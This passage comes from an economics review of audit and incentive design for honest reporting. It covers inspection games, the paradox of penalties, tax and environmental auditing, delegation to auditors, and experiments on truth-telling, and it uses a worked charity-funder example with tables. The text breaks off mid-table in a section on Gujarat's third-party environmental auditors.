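More generous treatment is safer when the agent could not have prevented the problem. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, study a problem that strikes a supplier at a random moment and that only the supplier notices. The supplier can hide it from auditors at a cost. The buyer's best policy is to pay part of the repair bill if the supplier reports the problem at once. The supplier's share of the bill starts low and rises over time. When hiding always works, the share stops rising at the cost of hiding, because a supplier facing a larger bill would rather hide the problem. The buyer then audits at a random time, and if the audit finds nothing, the share returns to its starting level. Wang and colleagues mention that Levi's drops suppliers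 that conceal violations but works on a solution with those that disclose them. Paying for repairs cannot make the problem more common in their model, because the supplier has no way to prevent it, but it would in the running example.

### Rewarding early warnings

An admission is most useful when it comes early enough for the principal to act on it, but acting on it can make effort harder to reward. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model a manager who first chooses how hard to work on a project and then privately learns its chance of success. The manager reports this chance to the firm, which can cancel the project. The firm sees the outcome only if it lets the project finish. It can tie the manager's pay to the outcome but cannot pay less than a set minimum.

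If the firm never cancels the project, it can get honest reports without paying extra for them. It pays a bonus for success and ignores the report when setting pay, so the manager has no reason to lie. The firm can still use the warning, for example by licensing another technology as a backup. Levitt and Snyder's general condition is that the firm's response must not change the project's outcome or stop the firm from seeing it. The manager must also be risk-neutral.

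Cancelling a project is different because the firm then never sees the outcome, which would have been its only evidence of effort. To get honest warnings, the firm has to pay managers whose projects it cancels. Careless managers collect that payment more often than careful ones, so the firm has to raise the bonus for success to keep managers working.

Suppose success earns the firm 10 and failure loses it 10. Without effort, the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Effort costs the manager 0.2 and works like a second draw from the same range, and the manager keeps the higher of the two. The manager's minimum pay is 0. Levitt and Snyder's formulas then give these results.

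| Rule | Pay after success | Pay after cancellation | Firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | 1.20 | none | 2.53 |
| Cancel if the chance is below 50% | 2.40 | 1.20 | 2.47 |
| Cancel if the chance is below about 34% | 1.63 | 0.55 | 2.85 |
| Flat pay, no effort, cancel below 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |

Under all of these rules, a manager whose project finishes and fails gets nothing. An honest warning that leads to cancellation pays more than that but less than success. It pays what a manager at the cutoff could expect to earn by staying silent. If the cutoff is a 34 percent chance of success and success pays 1.63, that is 0.34 × 1.63, or about 0.55. Managers with a lower chance of success prefer to give the warning, and those with a higher chance prefer to continue.

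Projects with less than an even chance of success lose money on average, so the firm would like to cancel them all. But it earns more by promising to continue those with a 34 to 50 percent chance, about one project in seven. Projects just below an even chance lose very little on average, while cancelling them weakens the link between effort and pay. Levitt and Snyder prove that whenever the firm wants high effort, it should continue some projects it expects to lose money.

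This works only if the firm can commit to its cutoff, because once a manager reports a 45 percent chance of success, the firm is better off cancelling. If managers expect this, the cutoff rises to 50 percent and the firm earns 2.47, less than the 2.53 it would earn by never asking for warnings. A firm that cannot commit can avoid the problem by letting the manager decide whether to cancel. Under the same three levels of pay, the manager will cancel exactly the projects below 34 percent. Levitt and Snyder also suggest moving a team off site with its own budget, or having a boss who is too busy to interfere.

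The funder faces a milder version of this conflict. It learns about effort from pilots that have already finished, so refusing to expand a project destroys no evidence. If it asked for warnings halfway through and stopped the weak pilots, it would face the same trade-off as the firm.

### When only the agent sees the result

The firm in that model eventually sees the outcome of any project it does not cancel. In *Optimal contract under moral hazard with soft information* (Roger, 2012), the principal can only audit the manager's report. The manager works, privately observes the result and then reports it. The audit is more likely to catch larger exaggerations, and a manager who is caught receives nothing.

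Pay has to rise with reported results to motivate effort, but this also gives managers a reason to exaggerate. The best contract in this model pays nothing for reported results below a threshold and an increasing amount above it. A manager with a very poor result gets nothing for admitting it and nothing if an audit exposes a lie, so exaggerating can only help. The contract therefore never makes every manager report truthfully, and the false reports come from those with the worst results.

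Stronger incentives also need better audits. In Border and Sobel's model, a principal that can pay larger rewards needs fewer audits, but in Roger's model, audit quality and the strength of incentives rise and fall together. In the running example, if effort cost the charity 0.3 instead of 0.2, the gap between what good and bad projects earn would have to be 0.75, and a funder without fines would have to audit three quarters of "good" reports to create it.

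Roger contrasts this result with that of Mookherjee and Png, whose principal can get both effort and complete honesty by paying a separate reward for reports that an audit confirms. He objects that the reward may have to be extremely large and that executives' contracts don't usually include a bonus for not misleading shareholders. But his own conclusion depends on limiting penalties and on giving the principal only one payment to motivate both effort and honesty. He notes that harsh enough penalties would restore truthful reporting. The funder in the running example also gets both honesty and effort when p(1 + F) is at least 0.5. Roger's result is therefore a reason for caution about simple performance pay, but it does not show that honesty and effort always conflict.

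Sometimes the principal does best to keep pay independent of reports. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li, 2026) studies a firm that hires a scientist to develop a drug. The firm can see a success, but only the scientist sees the promising results that may come before it. Suppose a month's work costs the scientist 1 and succeeds with probability 0.25 if the drug is viable and 0.05 if not. A scientist who knows the drug is viable needs a success bonus of 4 to cover the cost, while one who thinks it has an even chance of being viable needs about 6.7. If the firm cut the bonus whenever the scientist reported promising results, the scientist would hide them.

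The best contract fixes the success bonus for each period in advance, regardless of what the scientist reports. The bonus rises during a research stage, then drops to a level at which only scientists who have had good news keep working, so the firm learns what a scientist knows from whether they continue. Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health, which uses progress reports to decide whether to continue a grant but generally fixes the amount for each year at the start.

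Bad news is easier to obtain in this setting. Li gives conditions under which the scientist has no reason to hide bad news and the firm stops the project after hearing it. A scientist who must put in the work and earns a bonus only for success gains little by continuing with a hopeless drug. The charity differs because it values an expansion even when the project is bad. A funder could reduce this problem by making expansion less attractive to charities whose projects don't work, for instance by tying part of the budget to later results.

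### Agents who would rather not know

All of these agents learn about their failures without effort. In practice, many agents have to look for their failures, and harsh treatment of what they find can discourage them from looking. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, give the example of the Coors Brewing Company in Colorado. A costly internal review found that beer spilled during production was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then used the company's disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions otherwise.

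They attribute this to the documents and witnesses an investigation leaves, which make it easier for the regulator to detect whatever the company does not fix. Suppose a plant causes harm of 100. It could fix the problem for 60 but must first spend 10 to find the source. The regulator discovers unfixed harm 30 percent of the time if the plant has investigated and 15 percent of the time if it hasn't. With a fine of 333, a plant that has investigated expects to pay 100 if it doesn't fix the problem, so it will fix it. But a plant that never investigates expects to pay only 50, less than the 70 it would spend on investigating and fixing. It therefore doesn't investigate, although doing so and fixing the problem would leave society better off by 30.

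The table compares several ways of setting the fine, using the same plant.

| Rule | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking and fixing | Cost of looking and not fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine of 333 | 50 | 70 | 110 |
| No fine after disclosure, 333 otherwise | 50 | 70 | 10 |
| Fine of 333 after an investigation, 667 without one | 100 | 70 | 110 |
| Fine of 100 after disclosure, 667 otherwise | 100 | 70 | 110 |

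Complete immunity for disclosure gets the plant to investigate and report the harm, but not to fix it. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite Dana (1996), who objected that immunity weakens firms' incentives to prevent and fix violations. They reply that the regulator can encourage investigation without making violations cheaper by raising fines on firms that don't investigate, as in the third row. Guerrero and Innes report that across US states, limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution while sweeping immunity increased it, which fits both points.

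A waiver that requires both disclosure and correction would not change this plant's choice, because looking and fixing would still cost 70, while staying ignorant would cost 50. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted roughly this kind of waiver in 1995.

The problem with the third row is that the regulator may not know which firms investigated. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes. One, contrary to the usual instinct, is to lower the fine when the regulator finds the harm through the kind of incriminating evidence that investigations create. Suppose such documents turn up in 70 percent of the cases against firms that investigated and in 20 percent of the others. If the fine is 133 with documents and 800 without them, either kind of firm expects to pay 100. (Their article gives the first fine as one third of the harm, but by their equations it should be four thirds.)

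The fourth row shows their second substitute, a discount for disclosure. A firm can prove a violation only if it has investigated, so disclosure is a proxy for investigation. However, firms may report small problems to draw attention away from serious ones. The discount also saves only some enforcement costs, because the regulator must still be ready to inspect firms that report nothing. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), an evaluation of the EPA's policy, likewise finds that self-policing reduces inspection costs without eliminating them.

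Their last proposal adds a penalty for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. Criminal law often does the opposite, punishing a firm more for harm it knew about. This proposal requires the regulator to know roughly what repairs cost, and all three proposals require estimates of how much an investigation raises the chance of detection.

The funder can create the same problem. Suppose the charity must spend 0.04 on an evaluation to learn whether its pilot worked, and otherwise claims success without knowing. If it has made the effort, it expects a bad result 40 percent of the time, and the evaluation changes its report only in those cases. To justify the cost of evaluating, an admission must therefore be worth at least 0.04/0.4 = 0.1 more to the charity than a false claim. With F = 0.5, this raises the lowest workable b from 0.25 to 0.35 and lowers the funder's payoff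 from 4.7 to 4.3.

Without a fine, b would have to be at least 0.6, but the charity will work only if b is no more than 0.5, so no value of b will make it work, evaluate the pilot and report the result honestly. The same is true if the funder waives the fine for charities that made a false claim without checking, because a charity can then avoid the fine by not evaluating. If the funder can see whether an evaluation took place, it does better to require one and pay for it, because b can then return to 0.25 with the fine or 0.5 without it.

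## What happens when the principal cannot commit to its audits?

The best rules so far depend on audits that the funder does not want to carry out, because auditing an honest charity costs money and finds nothing. A promised reward adds to the cost. Under the fee and bonus of 0.4 described earlier, auditing an honest charity costs the funder 1.8, because it pays for the audit and the bonus and gives up the fee.

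A contract does not easily commit a principal to its audits. Khalil (1991), in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts*, points out that it is hard to check whether a principal has audited with the probability it promised, and that the principal can save money by auditing less carefully. Politics can also prevent commitment. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, gives the example of the EPA. The law fixes its emission standards, but Congress votes on its enforcement budget every year, so the agency cannot promise to inspect a set share of firms. Khalil allows an exception for principals, such as regulators, that deal with the same agents for years and have a reputation to protect.

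### The inspection game

Suppose the funder decides whether to audit only after reading the report, and the fine F is at least 1. Then only its commitment to audit matters. The best committed rule refuses every admitted failure and accepts every unaudited "good" report, and the funder would want to do both even without a commitment.

If no charity lied, the funder would not audit, and then every charity with a bad project would lie. If they all lied, the funder would audit as often as it could, and with a fine above 1 they would do better to tell the truth. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

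An audit costs 1 and saves 10 if the report is false, so it just pays for itself when one "good" report in ten is false. If charities with bad projects lie with probability λ, this requires

0.6λ / (0.4 + 0.6λ) = 0.1,

which gives λ = 2/27, or about 7.4 percent. To leave a charity with a bad project indifferent, the funder must audit "good" reports with probability 1/(1 + F), the same rate that a committed funder needs.

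Audits break even on average, so the funder earns what it would earn by accepting every "good" report without a check. That is 4 − 0.6 × 2/27 × 10, or about 3.56, regardless of the size of the fine. The last two columns of the table show what changes if the funder keeps the fines it collects.

| Fine | "Good" reports audited | Bad agents who lie | Funder earns | Funder earns with commitment | Bad agents who lie, funder keeps fines | Funder earns, keeping fines |
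|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7.4% | 3.56 | 3.80 | 6.7% | 3.60 |
| 3 | 25% | 7.4% | 3.56 | 3.90 | 5.6% | 3.67 |
| 9 | 10% | 7.4% | 3.56 | 3.96 | 3.7% | 3.78 |
| 99 | 1% | 7.4% | 3.56 | 4.00 | 0.6% | 3.96 |

When the funder cannot commit to audits, rewarding confirmed reports increases lying and lowers its earnings. Suppose the funder must pay the bonus of 0.4 whenever an audit confirms a report, and collects the fee of 0.4 otherwise, but can choose not to audit. Because the bonus makes audits of honest charities more expensive, the funder will audit only if at least about 17 percent of "good" reports are false. Lying rises to 14 percent, and the funder's earnings fall from 3.56 to 3.36. With commitment and a fine of 1, the same fee and bonus would have raised its earnings from 3.80 to 3.89.

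### The paradox of penalties

A larger fine therefore reduces audits and leaves lying unchanged, which is the inspection game's paradox of penalties. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, derives it for drivers who would like to speed and police who would rather not patrol if everyone obeys the law. The rate of speeding has to leave the police indifferent between patrolling and not patrolling, so it depends only on the police's payoffs. A heavier penalty changes only the drivers' payoffs, so the police patrol less and drivers speed as often as before. Tsebelis finds the same for policies that make obeying the law more rewarding. He thinks Becker's theory of deterrence goes wrong by treating the police as a risk that doesn't respond to drivers' behavior.

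A principal that cannot commit to its audits should therefore try to make them cheaper. If an audit cost the funder 0.5 instead of 1, only one "good" report in twenty would have to be false for an audit to be worthwhile. Lying would fall to 3.5 percent and the funder would earn 3.79, which it could not achieve by raising the fine.

Tsebelis argues that the result survives if the police move first, because the police will want to cut patrols once drivers slow down. But this assumes that the police cannot commit to a patrol plan. A funder that can commit gains from every increase in the fine, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves in general that higher penalties never hurt such a principal.

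The paradox also assumes that the principal gets nothing from the fine. In Khalil's model the principal collects it, so the larger the penalty, the fewer lies it takes to justify an audit. As the penalty grows very large, both cheating and audits become extremely rare. The last two columns of the table follow the same logic and largely restore Becker's conclusion.

If audits make mistakes, letting the funder keep the fine can create the opposite problem, too many audits. Suppose evaluators wrongly flag a tenth of honest charities and the funder keeps a fine of 30. Auditing an honest charity then brings in 3 on average, more than the combined cost of 2 for the audit and the good projects lost to false alarms. *Contracts in the Shadow of the Law* (Finkle 2010) finds the same problem in a model of lawsuits, where a principal that cannot commit sues too often when the award is large, even though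 it believes the agent has done nothing wrong.

Fines also matter when the funder is short of auditors. If the fine F is between 0 and 1, auditing half of "good" reports is not enough to deter lies as long as the funder accepts the rest. In equilibrium, the funder accepts only a share F of the unaudited "good" reports, and two thirds of charities with bad projects lie. The funder earns 1.6 for any fine in this range. Raising the fine above 1 cuts the share of these charities that lie to 7.4 percent, because the available audits are then enough.

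Tsebelis accepts that heavier penalties may reduce violations until the police adjust, but his evidence that they have no effect in the long run is indirect. He cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is consistent with his theory, but also with a deterrent effect that the studies were too weak to detect. Laboratory experiments can test his prediction more directly.

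### Tax returns and purchase contracts

With more than two types, the principal has to decide which lies to look for. Reinganum and Wilde (1986), in *Equilibrium Verification and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Compliance*, study a tax authority that chooses its audits after reading the returns. In a working paper on the same problem, *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion* (1984), they find that the authority puts less effort into checking higher reported incomes, and that richer taxpayers understate their income by less.

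Border and Sobel's principal, which can commit to its audits, also audits high reports less often, even though every report in their model is true. Without commitment, this pattern depends on evasion. The authority investigates most intensively where it expects to recover the most, so the low reports it focuses on must conceal the most income. This result applies to people the authority cannot tell apart in advance. When it can distinguish between groups, the group with better opportunities for high income understates its income more, and the authority investigates that group more.

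A principal that cannot promise audits can write the rest of the contract so that it will want to audit later. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studies a principal that buys goods from a supplier whose costs may be low or high. A low-cost supplier is tempted to claim high costs. When the buyer can commit to audits, the usual remedy is to order less from suppliers who claim high costs, which makes the false claim less profitable. Khalil finds that a buyer that cannot commit should instead order more from these suppliers than it would if it knew their costs.

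Suppose a unit costs the supplier 1 or 2, an audit costs 1, and a supplier caught lying receives only his true cost and pays the buyer a penalty of 2. If the buyer orders 4 units at the high price, it gains 4 + 2 = 6 from catching a lie, so it will audit once one in six high-cost claims is false. If it orders 6 units, it gains 8, so it will audit once one in eight is false. The larger order therefore reduces lying, but it means buying units that are worth less than they cost. It also makes each lie more profitable, so the buyer has to audit 75 percent of high-cost claims instead of 67 percent. Khalil's general result also has the principal auditing more often without commitment than with it.

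### Keeping part of the promise

Some principals can commit to how often they audit but not to how they treat the people they audit. Border and Sobel consider brigands who can commit to how often they search a village but not to leaving anything behind. Since they take everything from anyone they search, honest or not, they cannot offer a refund for a confirmed report. Border and Sobel prove that such a principal does no better with random audits than with a rule that audits each report always or never. In their example with three levels of wealth, the inability to commit to refunds lowers net revenue from 1.10 to 1.00.

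Ahmadzadeh separates commitment to limits from commitment to inspections in a model without payments. A regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm that knows its own technology and can shut down or leave if the limit is too strict. If the regulator can commit to both, it inspects some firms at random and rewards those it finds honest with a laxer limit than it would otherwise choose. If it can commit to only one, it gives up both the random inspections and the reward.

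A regulator that can commit only to limits does at least as well as one that can commit only to inspections. It can make its inspections credible by announcing that if a report calls for an inspection and none takes place, it will set a limit so strict that the firm will reject it. The regulator would then get nothing if it skipped the inspection, so it has a reason to inspect.

The funder could similarly write into its charter that it may expand only projects its evaluators have tested. An audit of an honest "good" report is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 to the funder, so charities can expect it to use every evaluator it has. With a fine of 0.5 and enough evaluators to audit half of the "good" reports, the funder earns 1.8, compared with 1.6 without commitment and 2.8 with full commitment. At fines above 1, the charter would be a mistake unless the funder had many more evaluators, because the funder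 would give up the 3.56 it can earn without the charter.

### Handing the audits to someone else

Border and Sobel suggest that their brigands might set up a bureaucracy whose officials have their own reasons to follow the announced rule. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, develop this idea for income tax. Their government can commit to publicly visible totals in its audit policy, but not to the details of how it spends its audit budget, because the public cannot verify those details. It does worse than it would with full commitment if it controls the audits itself, but it can do as well if it delegates them to a manager and ties his pay to the same totals. The manager has no better information than the government, but his pay can give him different aims.

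In the running example, suppose the funder hires an auditor who bears the cost of each audit and receives 100 for every lie he catches. He will audit as soon as one "good" report in a hundred is false, so lying falls to 0.7 percent. With a fine of 3, the funder earns 3.87 after paying him, close to the 3.90 it would earn with commitment. Raising the auditor's reward thus brings the funder close to the commitment payoff, which raising the charity's fine could not do. But the funder still has to keep its promise to pay 100 for a discovery that saves it only 10, and the auditor has a strong motive to report lies that never happened.

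This works because the auditor has only one kind of report to check. *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) shows what can go wrong when auditors choose among many kinds. To raise the most revenue, a tax authority should audit only firms that report less than some threshold, and often enough to deter any firm from falsely reporting an income that low. Every cheating firm then reports exactly the threshold, so the audits never catch anyone.

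Auditors who earn a share of the evasion they uncover will stop auditing low reports and instead audit firms that report income at the threshold, because those firms are the ones hiding income. Their audits find evasion more often, but nothing then deters firms from reporting less than the threshold. If auditors earn nothing for results, they have no reason to work. Di Porto and colleagues also show that paying auditors for each cheater caught can be better for the authority than paying them in proportion to the money recovered.

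They apply their model to Italy's labour tax agency and cannot reject the hypothesis that its auditors try to catch as many cheaters as possible. In their simulation, switching to a centrally imposed threshold rule would raise revenue by only about 5 percent, partly because the agency already collects more than 80 percent of the theoretical maximum. The estimate relies on the model to infer the incomes of unaudited firms. Still, it suggests that an agency can lose fairly little revenue even when its auditors have the wrong incentives.

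Delegation also creates a risk that the auditor will collude with the agent. A charity that expects to lose an expansion worth 1 and pay a fine of 3 would pay up to 4 for a favourable finding. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even when the sanctions for fraud are severe.

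Another approach lets the principal do the audits but limits what the principal knows. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the agent reports to a mediator, who picks a contract partly at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report.

With a fine of 3, the funder could use a mediator that asks each charity how its pilot went and then sends the funder a list of projects to audit. The list contains a quarter of the claimed successes, chosen at random, and just enough admitted failures to make up a tenth of the list. The funder is willing to audit every project on the list because one in ten is bad and it cannot tell which. Charities that admitted failure lose nothing by being listed, since they would not have got an expansion anyway and the mediator confirms afterwards that they owe no fine. A charity that lies to the mediator faces a one-in-four chance of an audit, which is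 just enough to deter it. No charity has to lie for audits to be worthwhile, and the funder earns 3.89, almost as much as with commitment.

### Designing for the worst equilibrium

Even a principal that keeps its promises can get a bad result if its rule has more than one equilibrium. With a fine of 3 and a promise to audit exactly a quarter of "good" reports, a charity with a bad project is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The funder earns 3.90 if all such charities are honest but loses 0.75 if they all lie. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* assumes that agents play the equilibrium that is worst for the principal, and looks for the audit rule with the best guaranteed result.

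The funder can fix this by auditing 26 percent of "good" reports, which makes lying strictly worse than honesty and guarantees the funder about 3.90. Auditing 25.1 percent would be slightly better, and 25.01 percent better still, but at exactly 25 percent the guarantee fails. So there may be no best rule, though the principal can get as close as it likes to the best guarantee.

The general model has many types of agent, who receive larger benefits for claiming higher types. One of its examples is a US welfare programme that pays only people who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. For any set of audit probabilities, agents below some cutoff all make the false claim worth most after allowing for audits, and those above the cutoff tell the truth. The best guarantee may leave some agents lying, because deterring all of them can cost too much. The cutoff pattern lets an algorithm find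 a nearly best rule by comparing about m² candidates for m types, or about 10,000 for 100 types.

The principal doesn't have to know how common each type is. If it faces a new population in every round, a learning version of the algorithm adjusts the audits after each round based on how well it went. Its total shortfall against the best fixed rule in hindsight grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound on the average shortfall.

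These audit rules are fixed in advance for each report. An adaptive rule lets the principal see all the reports before choosing whom to audit. The funder expects 40 percent of charities to report "good", so if more do, it knows that some are lying and can audit everyone who made that claim. This threat removes the equilibria with unexpected lies, but it does not improve the best guarantee if each audit has a constant cost and penalties rise no faster than benefits in percentage terms. Slightly more frequent fixed audits, like the 26 percent above, already remove those equilibria.

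Adaptive rules are more useful when the principal has a fixed number of audits. Each extra liar then makes an audit less likely for the others, which Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984) call a congestion effect in *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*. Suppose the funder has enough evaluators to audit 20 percent of all charities, sends them to charities that report "good", and has promised to accept unaudited claims. With a fine of 2, there are three equilibria.

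| Share of bad agents who lie | Charities reporting "good" | Chance of an audit | Value of a lie | Funder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | −0.5 | 3.8 |
| One third | 60% | 33% | 0 | 2.5 |
| All | 100% | 20% | 0.4 | −1.0 |

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* gives the audit budget needed to avoid the outcome in the bottom row. If the budget is too small to deter lies when everyone makes the highest claim, then everyone making that claim is an equilibrium under any audit rule. In the example, the funder needs enough evaluators for just over a third of all charities. It can then normally audit just over a third of "good" reports, which uses evaluators for about 13 percent of charities, and send the remaining evaluators if too many charities report success. With a fine above 4, its original capacity to audit 20 percent of charities would be enough.

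Charities have good reason to believe that the principal will carry out the audits it holds in reserve, because audits made in response to many false claims catch liars and recover their cost. They have less reason to expect the routine audits, which fall on honest charities.

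## How do people respond to rewards and punishments for honest reporting?

In experiments, a reward for a confirmed report and a fine on a proven liar do not deter lying equally well, even when they change the expected payoff of lying relative to telling the truth by the same amount. They should deter it equally if agents decide by comparing these expected payoffs, as the models assume.

### Rewards and fines of equal value

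Henderson (2024), in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*, tested this prediction on 815 people recruited through Amazon's online task marketplace. Each saw a virtual coin flip that entitled them to the lower of two payments, about $0.50, and could gain about $0.50 more by misreporting the result. They knew the chance of an audit and what would follow from one. Henderson set the payments so that, for a given chance of an audit, cheating was equally profitable on average whether audits led to rewards for honesty or fines for cheating.

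| What an audit brings | Chance of audit | Average gain from cheating | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0 | $0.50 | 24% |
| $1 reward for honesty | 1% | $0.49 | 27% |
| $1 fine for cheating | 1% | $0.49 | 15% |
| $1 reward for honesty | 10% | $0.40 | 34% |
| $1 fine for cheating | 10% | $0.40 | 10% |
| $10 reward for honesty | 1% | $0.40 | 16% |
| $10 reward and $1 fine | 1% | $0.39 | 7% |

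With a 10 percent chance of an audit, more than three times as many people cheated under the reward as under the fine. The $1 reward may even have encouraged cheating, though the rise from 24 to 34 percent could be chance (p = 0.07). Contrary to what risk aversion predicts, the $10 reward did much better than the $1 reward at the same average cost and with a tenth of the audits.

The last row comes closest to Border and Sobel's schemes, which punish liars and also reward confirmed reports. Adding the $10 reward to a 1 percent chance of a fine cut cheating from 15 to 7 percent (p = 0.04). (Henderson's text describes this test as a comparison with the 10 percent chance of a fine, but the statistic matches the 1 percent chance.) So the results give some support for adding a large reward for confirmed reports to a fine, but none for replacing the fine with small rewards.

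The groups had only 102 to 126 people each, the stakes were small, and everyone played once. Henderson considers loss aversion, fear and the greater salience of punishments, and finds that none explains the whole pattern.

### When inspectors choose whether to check

Henderson fixed the audit rate in advance, but many principals decide whether to audit after the fact. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested bonuses and fines in an inspection game in which workers choose high or low effort and employers choose whether to pay for an inspection. In theory, fines should raise compliance and bonuses should lower it. In the experiment, fines did raise compliance, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. In their briefing *Bankers, beware*, joint earnings are 19 percent higher with fines than with bonuses. Employers received all of that gain, since workers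 earned less with fines than without them.

Rewards worked better when employers could use their own judgement. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016), the same people met repeatedly, and employers could reward or punish workers whether or not they had inspected them. Rewards improved behavior more than sanctions did, and employers who had both relied mainly on rewards. A funder that works with the same charities for years may be closer to this case than to one with a fixed bonus, but using discretion would mean not announcing its rewards in advance.

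Other experiments test Tsebelis's paradox of penalties. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) and *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describe an experiment with 196 people. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it caught a thief. Everyone played 15 rounds with a fine of 6 points and 15 with a fine of 25, and the order differed between sessions.

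In equilibrium, the larger fine should cut inspections from 83 to 20 percent and leave theft at 50 percent. In the experiment, it reduced inspections by less than predicted and also reduced theft, because thieves responded to inspectors who checked less often than predicted when the fine was low and more often when it was high. For a funder that cannot commit to audits, this suggests that a larger fine would reduce lying, at least for a while. Rauhut finds that people learn slowly in this game, so 15 rounds may be too few to rule out Tsebelis's prediction that a larger fine leaves theft unchanged in the long run.

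Agents also have to guess how often the principal audits. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take money meant for the German Red Cross. That member knew the fine but not the chance of detection, which another member chose and paid for. Larger fines came with more monitoring when a participant had chosen the fine, although by Becker's logic they should come with less. Monitoring did not rise with the fine when a computer had drawn it at random.

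The potential takers did not anticipate this. 34 percent of them expected more monitoring when the fine was larger and 33 percent expected less, so average beliefs hardly changed with the size of the fine. They still took less often when the fine was larger. A funder should announce its audit rate, because charities will not infer it from the size of the fine. The finding about monitoring is less certain, because only 27 of the 151 groups that chose their own fine picked one of the two highest levels.

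Large fines are also less effective if people are reluctant to impose them. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) finds that participants acting as judges punish suspects less often when the fine is high and the evidence is uncertain. They care far more about sparing the innocent than about catching the guilty. A rule that combines error-prone audits with a very large fine therefore depends on officials being willing to impose the fine despite the uncertainty.

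### People who tell the truth without an audit

In Henderson's experiment, 76 percent of people told the truth when there was no audit. Such honesty is common in experiments. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 studies with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries. The subjects privately observed a random event, such as a die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but the researchers knew what a group of honest people would report on average. Subjects gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the payments 500-fold or repeating the task up to 50 times did not change this.

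Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. The only explanations that fit the evidence combine a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. In one test, they raised the chance of a high-paying draw from 10 to 60 percent, and the share of people who lied to get the higher payment rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false claim of a high-paying draw attracts less suspicion when such draws are common. People also lied less when the researchers could see the true result, even though lying carried no penalty.

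If this carries over to charities, lying about a failed pilot will be more tempting in fields where most pilots succeed. A funder could also reduce lying by making sure it eventually sees the results, even if it punishes no one.

Naturally honest agents also change the advice for the running example. In the case with no fine, fixed project quality and audits of half of "good" reports, suppose a share h of charities with bad projects admit it whatever the incentives. If the funder refuses every charity that admits a bad project and accepts every unaudited "good" report, only the other charities with bad projects lie, and the funder earns 0.5 + 3.3h. The table compares this rule with the two that keep every charity honest.

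| Share of bad agents who are honest by nature | Expand half of admitted failures | Refuse admitted failures, accept unaudited "good" reports | Refuse admitted failures and unaudited "good" reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 2.15 | 1.80 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 2.98 | 1.80 |

Once more than about 9 percent of these charities are honest by nature, paying for admissions costs the funder more than tolerating the remaining lies. Above about 39 percent, the funder also does better to accept unaudited claims. If charities behaved like Henderson's unaudited participants, the funder's situation would be close to the one in the bottom row, and it should tolerate some lying.

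There are reasons not to rely on this. The rule in the third column expands half of the projects run by charities that lie about failure and none of those run by charities that admit it, so over several rounds the dishonest charities would grow at the expense of the honest ones. Honest charities might also stop admitting failure once they saw dishonest ones getting the money. Most of the evidence comes from individuals who reported a die roll or a coin flip and had no staff to keep employed or client to please.

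### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Honesty was much rarer among people whose living depended on favourable reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants, selected at random.

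The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when.
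- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In this report's terms, the auditor is the agent and the back-check is the audit. The second-year pay rule rewards confirmed reports and penalizes inaccurate ones, while the average fee stays the same.

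Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The first two rows of the table cover airborne particulates, and the last covers all pollutants.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
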